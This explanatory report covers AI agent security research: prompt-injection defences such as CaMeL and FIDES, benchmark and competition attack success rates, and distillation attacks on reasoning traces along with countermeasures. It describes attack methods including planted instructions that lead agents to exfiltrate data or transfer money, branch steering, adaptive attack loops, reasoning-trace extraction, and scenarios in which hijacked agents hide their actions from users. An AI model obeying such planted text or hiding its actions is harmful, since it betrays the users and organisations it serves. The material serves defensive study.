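These defences don't ensure that the agent's answers are true. Costa and colleagues note that if an employee asks for a summary of the latest emails, one of the emails can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent will send on as planned. FIDES tracks data that passes directly from one place to another, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may also be able to guess what it has read.

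### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs simulated office tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against the full system, but the researchers dismissed these after inspecting them. Their reasons for dismissing such cases included that the policy allowed the action, or that the attack had only altered some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, and an organization might still object to some of the results.

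The cost appears when there is no attack:

| Share of tasks completed with GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four groups, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Some failures were the model's mistakes, such as confusing variable names, and a stronger model made fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures resulted from the protection itself. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

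Published assessments disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping "comparable task performance". Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from provable defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% of tasks, and FIDES loses more than that with GPT-4o.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that a language model rewrote based on which ones had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary task completion. Two other designs that restrict the agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points in the main results. ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if the value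 can be traced to the user. Ma is also the lead author of ROPE, so the comparison isn't neutral, though CaMeL's loss of usefulness is consistent with the FIDES results.

The wording of the request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests that specify everything, requests that leave a detail to outside text, and requests that leave the action itself open, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the action was open, and in at most 64% for the other two kinds of request. Fernhill's employee left only the address open, and could have avoided the problem by including it in the request.

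### Asking a person

Kolluri and colleagues consider task completion an unfair test of agents with labels. Products such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex already ask a person before taking consequential actions. Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but needs the user's approval for others. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break a policy, so its benefit should be measurable as a drop in the number of questions.

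In their AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. The researchers then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planning model takes the policies into account and tries to avoid breaking them. Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of tasks, FIDES 50% and the ordinary agent 24%.

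Asking people for approval less often helps security as well as convenience, because people who face constant requests start to approve them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The PRUDENTIA experiments, however, assume that a person would stop every malicious action.

PRUDENTIA also lets the user endorse a document instead of approving each action based on it, so an email with ten tasks requires one approval instead of ten. But if the user endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction, the software will treat that instruction as trusted. The user therefore has to read the email carefully, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

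In Fernhill's case, the employee would see a request to send the report to an address that looks right, and may know the auditor's address no better than the agent does. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that such requests should show where the data came from. A warning that outsiders can edit the meeting notes would give the employee a reason to check.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly tells companies' security teams that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take. The planted order exploits this weakness, since Fernhill's agent has no reason to open the supplier list for this task.

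### Taking the designs beyond one agent

Several research groups have extended CaMeL in 2026. Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before it runs. In Fernhill's program, the code alone shows that the recipient's address will come from the quarantined model. Their software can reject such a program before it opens any documents and request a better one from the planning model. It can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. The check is deliberately cautious about loops, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

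Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and the original guarantee fails in that setting. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without any policies, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent handled the database text safely, but pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planning model treated the message as a request from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

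The researchers address this gap by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. The separate channels also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

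Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write programs that allowed for many possibilities, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for the AgentDojo benchmark. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

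An attacker still cannot add a step to such a program, but can choose which of its existing steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

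Agents that type commands into a terminal pose a similar difficulty. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle on such agents, and it hardly changed the attack success rate. Progent, which reduced usefulness so little in the comparison by Ma and colleagues, made the terminal agents 64–75% less useful on three of four models. *INFUSE* cautions that these results apply to its own adaptations, not to every version of CaMeL or Progent. Still, an organization can't assume that a design which works for email will protect an agent with a command line, or keep it as useful.

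## Experiments on training a copy, and on spoiling it

A rival can train a student model on another model's text alone, but we can't tell from the mathematics how good the student will be. Results in 2023 suggested it would not be very good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied open models trained to imitate commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the open models' style and made them better at following instructions, but they still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The people hired to rate the answers had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

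On that evidence, Fernhill's rival would have got a program that wrote like Fernhill's lawyers but missed the break clauses. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model. But if two companies had equally good base models, either could easily copy the other's style.

### Why reasoning traces changed the result

Early in 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on reasoning that its R1 model had written, and the s1 study produced a capable reasoning model from only 1,000 examples. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites an earlier project, O1 Journey, in which a base model trained on tens of thousands of reasoning traces outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview.

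A student model learns more from a reasoning trace than from a bare answer because the trace breaks a hard prediction into easy ones. Suppose a lease began on 25 March 2024, and the tenant may give three months' notice from the third anniversary onwards. The tenant can first leave on 25 June 2027. A student trained only on that date has to guess the rule behind it. A trace shows that the third anniversary is 25 March 2027, that notice can't start earlier, and that adding three months gives 25 June. Each step follows from the one before, so the student can learn each of them.

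Some of the gain may not come from the teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that training on a Chinese model's outputs improved an American model's financial reasoning, but that a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score. Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, which promotes its own finance models, so they have a stake in the second finding. If that finding holds more widely, a jump in a rival's test scores is weak evidence that the rival took anything from its teacher.

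The students also didn't pick up the teacher's censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls, while every model trained on it stayed at the level of the original American base model. AI companies worry that safety training may not carry over either, so a student could learn from its teacher how to find software flaws without learning to refuse dangerous requests.

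### Copying first, practising afterwards

Someone serious about copying a model would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult questions many times and training makes its correct answers more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

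Copying a model through distillation can be useful even if practice through reinforcement learning works better. Distillation increased the number of problems that a student model could solve at least once in many tries, while reinforcement learning did more for accuracy on the first try. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the student never reaches a correct answer, so training on the stolen traces first helps the student produce some.

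This affects how to test a defence. Every earlier evaluation that Javaheri and colleagues knew of had measured the student immediately after distillation, when a defence appears most effective.

### Exact traces against summaries

The most widely used defence is to hide the exact trace and show customers a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an experiment testing its value. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that customers see and the other on the full traces, then gave both a light course of reinforcement learning. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives their scores on two tests of cybersecurity skill. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws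 in browser software and similar programs.

| Test conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest token budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest token budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest token budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest token budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |
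| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

With the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on exact traces clearly did better than the one trained on summaries. With only 16,000 tokens the order reversed, perhaps because a student that has learned to reason at length runs out of tokens. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much skill a copyist can take. But with some practice, the student trained on summaries rose from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, a gain much larger than the eight points that still separated it from the other student.

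Javaheri and colleagues then added a weak model, the "expander", to the copying process. It read each summary and final answer and wrote out a full line of reasoning that could have led to that answer. This reasoning didn't need to match the hidden trace, only to be about as useful for training. In a first test, with an open teacher whose real traces were available, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse after distillation than one trained on the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap had essentially disappeared on the two harder problem sets.

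They then attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 through their ordinary APIs. For comparison, they also extracted the hidden traces from the Claude and GPT models, using a method already disclosed to the companies. Again, training on the expanded summaries worked about as well as training on the real traces.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. OpenAI's student learned from the summaries without an expander and practised only lightly. Javaheri and colleagues trained students of at most 3 billion parameters, and only on mathematics, where a short summary may lose little. Summaries of long cybersecurity tasks probably lose more. OpenAI's scores are therefore decent evidence that exact traces are worth protecting, but little evidence of what a copyist could achieve by expanding the summaries first.

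Anthropic also shortens what customers see. According to ai.rud.is (2026), which discusses the company's August 2026 risk report, a smaller Claude model paraphrases many of the remarks an agent makes between tool calls. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in coding, offensive cybersecurity or biology. That threshold is ten times the size of the s1 dataset, although an agent transcript isn't the same kind of example. The company tested its defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts, which Javaheri and colleagues list among the evaluations that left out reinforcement learning.

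### What OpenAI's extraction test measured

Summaries protect a model's reasoning only if nobody can get at the original. Some APIs give a customer's software the reasoning in encrypted form, to send back with the next message. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign whose operators moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and got a model to write it out in readable form, without breaking the encryption, as 日本時事新聞 explains.

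GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after. Older, less protected models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. OpenAI also trained the model on attacks that had worked before, so that it would refuse requests for its reasoning, and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs. The output check includes the text that the model passes to its tools, where reasoning could otherwise leak unnoticed.

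To measure the effect, OpenAI had six kinds of attacker model try to extract the target model's reasoning. The attackers saw only what an outside customer can see, and they adjusted their approach to the target's responses. They extracted reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

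The attackers adapted, which makes this a better test than a fixed list of old tricks. But the model and its safeguards changed together, so it's unclear from the figures which change helped. Results from six automated attackers also don't show how well the safeguards would hold up against a team of people working for months. If the 0.2% applies to each attempt, someone trying to copy the model would need about 500,000 attempts to collect 1,000 traces, compared with about 1,900 before. That is a large obstacle, especially since OpenAI also bans suspicious accounts in bulk, but people running thousands of accounts might still try.

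In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early data that new methods cut the amount harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. This estimate covers real copyists, whereas OpenAI's figures come from simulated ones. But a company can count only the harvesting it recognises, so if a copyist learned to look like a customer, the measured amount would fall even though the harvesting continued.

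Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. As 日本時事新聞 points out, OpenAI's document gives no such figure, so it's hard to say how badly the fall to 0.2% affected honest customers.

### Poisoned and rewritten traces

Hiding a model's reasoning has drawbacks, so some researchers would rather show it and make it useless for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) alters the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. At every step, the software uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a model trained on it. It then makes the harmful tokens somewhat more likely, while staying close to what the teacher would otherwise have written.

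In an invented example, a teacher has a 60% chance of writing "so" next, a 39% chance of writing "then" and a 1% chance of writing a stray scrap of computer code. The software multiplies each probability by e^h, where h is the token's harm score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the scores are 0, 0 and 3, the chance of the stray code rises from 1% to about 17%. The teacher still writes something sensible most of the time, but the student can also learn from the occasional odd token.

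Zico Kolter, one of the method's developers, reported in a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling* that the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% while the teacher's was held at 80%. The traces looked mostly reasonable, except that the trace for a problem about schoolchildren's money might contain codes from a protocol for messages between computers. Kolter was sure that someone could get around the method with filters.

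Other researchers judge the traces more harshly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes them as often ungrammatical, with nonsense tokens and loops of repetition. A teacher retrained with a related method called DOGe abruptly changes the subject or repeats itself in different words. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher using antidistillation sampling switched to another language after an English question. It also notes that running the stand-in student during every answer takes extra computing power. The final answer can be right even when the reasoning is garbled, so a test that scores only the teacher's answers will miss most of the harm to readers.

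Javaheri and colleagues then trained the student models further with reinforcement learning. They tested three strengths of poisoning, which cut the teacher model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. After distillation, the poisoned students did worse than an unpoisoned one. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two more weakly poisoned sets of traces had almost caught up, and they did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning but no stolen traces. Only the strongest poisoning did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher too poor to learn from or to sell. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

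Newer methods try to keep reasoning traces useful to honest readers while making them less useful for training a copy. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes PART, which rewrites the trace without affecting the teacher's ability to answer correctly, and reports that it works against students of up to 32 billion parameters. But if the rewritten trace keeps the information, as the title says, an expander should be able to turn it back into something useful. *Hiding in Plain Sight* targets "thought anchors", the few sentences that matter most to the rest of the reasoning. Students trained on the altered traces did worse. A customer trying to follow the argument would presumably need those sentences too, and might not realise that anything was wrong, since the method aims to be hard to detect.

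A watermark is meant to identify the teacher after the copyist has trained a student, from the word preferences that the student has inherited. It does not stop the copyist from training a good student. The obvious way for the copyist to evade it is to reword the text before training on it. Javaheri and colleagues observe that subtle patterns in text often break under rephrasing. Their expander writes every trace afresh, so it would probably remove much of a watermark as a side effect.

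### Why final answers still teach

Even if a model's reasoning were perfectly hidden, customers would still have to see its answers. A copyist can train a "student" model directly on the answers of the original, or "teacher", and the Frontier Model Forum also describes less direct methods. In one, the copyist trains a third model to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, and trains the student until the third model can't tell them apart. In another, the copyist asks the teacher to grade work and explain the grades. Both methods also have legitimate uses.

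Often the answer contains the reasoning because the customer wanted it. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a mathematical proof. A provider that left out steps to hinder people copying its model would hinder the researcher just as much. Fernhill has the same problem. A property manager wants to know which clause is dangerous and why, and a rival could train a model on that explanation.

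A provider can refuse a whole subject if it is willing to lose the honest customers who ask about it. Javaheri and colleagues mention reports that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions stopped a rival from copying that skill. For other subjects, they recommend looking for patterns across many requests, though they admit this is hard to do in real time when the requests come from many accounts.

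OpenAI has also changed its rules, which since 20 November 2026 have forbidden customers to use its models to create tasks, grade answers or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. This gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but it does nothing about data the customer has already obtained.

### The customer who wants to check an agent

Hiding a model's reasoning also withholds it from people who have no interest in copying the model. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent is going astray. Without it, a bad process may run for longer before anyone notices.

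Providers argue that customers still get a summary, while full traces in bulk would pass dangerous skills to a model trained on them. OpenAI says even traces from permitted work can do this, because the trained model can apply what it learns beyond the original task. Summaries also reportedly keep a model from leaking passwords and API keys that appear in its reasoning, an advantage that Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge despite their doubts about summaries.

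O'Shei's objection is strongest for investigations after something has gone wrong. If Fernhill's email agent sends the supplier list to a stranger, the record of tool calls will show that it happened, and controls on those calls could have stopped it without anyone reading the reasoning. Finding out why the agent did it is harder, because a summary of its reasoning might leave out the planted instruction, and Fernhill has no original to compare it with. Poisoned traces would make this harder still, because Fernhill couldn't tell the agent's mistakes from the ones its provider had added.

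Developers also face more ordinary burdens. Many agents save money by shortening old messages or trimming the results of tool calls. With OpenAI's newer models, any such edit discards the reasoning after the edited point, so the model has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes gives a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, or to use its compression tool, which keeps the reasoning that follows. Anthropic has also asked some developers to change their software, and it charges for requests that its classifiers block.

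## Experiments on hijacking AI agents

Nobody can calculate how reliably a language model will ignore planted commands, so researchers measure it by attacking agents in simulated offices and banks.

### How to build an injection test

AgentDojo, the benchmark in the FIDES experiments, is a typical example. Each test combines a task from the user, a document containing planted text, a goal for the attacker, and an automatic check. In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account, so the software inserts a command to do this into text that the agent will read. Afterwards, a few lines of ordinary code check whether the money moved in the simulated bank. A separate check establishes whether the agent did what the user wanted.

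Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, used ordinary code for the checks because a language model acting as judge might itself fall for the planted text. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

| Simulated setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
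| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean the agent resisted. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones often obeyed the planted command but failed to carry it out. AgentDojo can therefore also give the agent the attacker's goal as a direct request, to test whether the agent can achieve it.

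In the first AgentDojo experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues used one generic message that told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. The attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a detector cut this to 8%. But they had not tailored the message to a particular model or defence. They considered a fixed set of attacks inadequate for that reason, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add stronger ones.

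### What human attackers achieved

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 leading models in a competition with $171,800 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition's 44 scenarios, each of which gave the agent simulated tools and a rule that participants tried to make it break. In one, the agent had to keep patients' medical records private. The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke every type of rule more than once.

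Dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%. The published overall rate is 12.7% because it counts successes per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts. The overall rate also combines two kinds of attack with very different results. Attacks that participants typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside data, such as a log entry. For attacks aimed at forbidden actions, rather than leaks or forbidden content, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones.

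The organizers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack broke the rule in 20–60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to an attacker with a stock of proven attacks, not a beginner. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

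Gray Swan's next competition, at the end of 2025, covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user. For example, an assistant looking for urgent email had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and then leave it out of an otherwise normal summary, so the user would have had no reason to check the inbox.

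Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. A stranger emailing Fernhill would know neither. But participants had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. They also didn't run out of ideas, since successes kept accumulating at roughly the same rate until the end. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

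### Ranking, marking and filtering

Most defences in these tests try to make the model or the software around it better at recognising an attack. Unlike CaMeL, they come with no guarantee, so test results are the only evidence that they work.

One approach, often called an instruction hierarchy, is to train the model to rank instructions by source. At Fernhill, the company's standing instructions would rank above the employee's request, and the request above anything in an invoice. The model trains on many conflicts between levels and learns to follow the higher one. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly fine-tuned its Gemini models on realistic scenarios in which an automated attacker had planted commands, and taught the models to carry on with the user's request.

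This training helps, though how much depends on the attack. SecurityWeek cites Google's results for an attack in which a program writes candidate texts, discards those that fail and refines the promising ones. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The two models may differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole drop, and an email agent that fails against this attack half the time is still unusable.

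OpenAI's later models do far better on its own tests, but indirect attacks are still harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the company's figures from August 2026. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks, got past GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts. In the indirect tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. This is probably partly because some legitimate tasks, such as working through a to-do list, require the model to follow instructions in outside text.

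Marking requires fewer resources because it needs no training. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to attend to the trusted part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads it last.

The third approach is a classifier, a separate program that looks for attacks. It can scan a document before the agent reads it, or check the agent's output before it takes effect. Google protects Gemini with classifiers and several other measures, such as removing suspicious web addresses and asking the user to confirm certain actions.

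Added safeguards help more in some settings than in others. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on an Anthropic safety report, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as a browser agent succeeded in 80.4% of cases without safeguards and 7.4% with them. VentureBeat reported that when the same model operated a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 attempts, safeguards reduced the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

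### Twelve defences, retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested twelve defences of these kinds. Some defended against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The researchers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. They concluded that none of the twelve was robust.

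The difference between fixed and adapted attacks was clearest for two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, but attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

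The adaptive attack runs in a loop. A language model proposes several versions of the planted text, and software tries each one and scores how close it came to success. The language model then revises the best versions to produce the next batch. In another variant, the scores also train the attacking model to write better attacks. Nasr and colleagues took existing methods, aimed them at one defence at a time and ran them for longer.

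A fixed list of attacks written to beat an earlier, often undefended model doesn't test a defence in this way, because the attacks don't change when they fail. If the defence disrupts their wording, all of them may fail even though a small change would get through. The defence's developers also know the list and can keep adjusting the defence until the score looks good. That score measures how well the defence handles old attacks, but a real attacker will see the defence first and write a new attack.

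One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching used a fake access rule that presented the attacker's actions as steps the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack and might make it more effective, because an agent more focused on finishing the user's task has more reason to complete the supposed first steps.

Training on known attacks has the same weakness if the model learns the examples instead of the general principle. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two of the twelve defences, use this kind of training. In its own testing, Google makes its attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about a system's vulnerability, according to its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*.

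The retest has limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and deliberately didn't study how much an attack would cost. They also tested each defence separately, while companies usually combine several. The attack loop needs feedback, which someone emailing Fernhill mostly wouldn't get. But if Fernhill's agent is a commercial product, the attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

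### Rates for recent models

AI companies publish some attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Decoder reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, highlighted the coding result for Claude Fable 5. According to OpenAI's October 2026 figures, relayed by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

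*FrontierBreach*, an outside test by PromptArmor, covers the newest models. PromptArmor is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable. It took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had discovered. These included attempts to steal data and install ransomware.

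| Model | Tester and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Rate is an average over attacks | 2.87% |
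| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor, office work | Apparently 5 runs per case | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor, office work | Apparently 5 runs per case | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor, office work | Apparently 5 runs per case | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor, office work | Apparently 5 runs per case | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor, office work | Apparently 5 runs per case | 10.0% |

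The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If it were 2.3%, an attacker would still fail in all of them about one time in twenty. PromptArmor's sample is also small. Its percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would make Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% five successful attacks. The company gives margins of error of 2.2 percentage points for Carbon, 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Fable 5.2. Carbon therefore probably did better than Fable 5.2, but the difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to tell which did better.

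The differences are much larger further down PromptArmor's ranking. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of runs against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and in 91.4% against Grok 4.5. An organization choosing a model for an agent could reasonably take a gap that large seriously, despite the vendor's interest in the subject.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

The tests measured different things, and the table shows rates of 0%, 2.0% and 10.0% for Opus 5. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ even more, with 3.77% in OpenAI's indirect tests and 33.3% in PromptArmor's.

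The experiments differ in what the attacker knows, what counts as success and how the model is set up. Gray Swan's participants could read the conversation they were attacking, while Google's automated attacker has to write text that will work without knowing the conversation. In AgentDojo, an attack meant to transfer money succeeds if the money moves, but Dziemian and colleagues usually required the agent to hide the attack as well. Only some tests use the provider's safeguards or allow the model to reason at length. Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for most of their models.

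VentureBeat objected to comparing two figures that companies had published, 31.5% for an Anthropic browser agent and 0.963 for an OpenAI model. The first was the success rate of an adaptive attacker across 129 browser environments. The second was a score for resisting known attacks in one setting. Comparing the numbers directly would penalise Anthropic for setting itself the harder test. Google gave no figure for Gemini 3.

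A fair comparison would change the model and keep everything else the same. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did this with 13 models on AgentDojo, using two routes of attack to see whether the comparisons between models held up. The title suggests that an organization shouldn't count on them holding up. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, an article in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, Salbego (2026) also proposes isolating one variable at a time, based on a study of 14 models.

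Most of these tests also run a model in a simulated setting, whereas Fernhill uses a finished product with its own tools and permissions. Gray Swan has started a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Its results should be more useful to a buyer than another score for a model on its own.

### One per cent, a hundred times

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

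1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Since email costs almost nothing to send, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more messages.

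The formula also shows why every rate should be reported with the number of attempts. In the table, the 2.0% for Opus 5 is the rate after 15 attempts, while the 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol is an average over single attacks. At 2.87% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 35% of the time.

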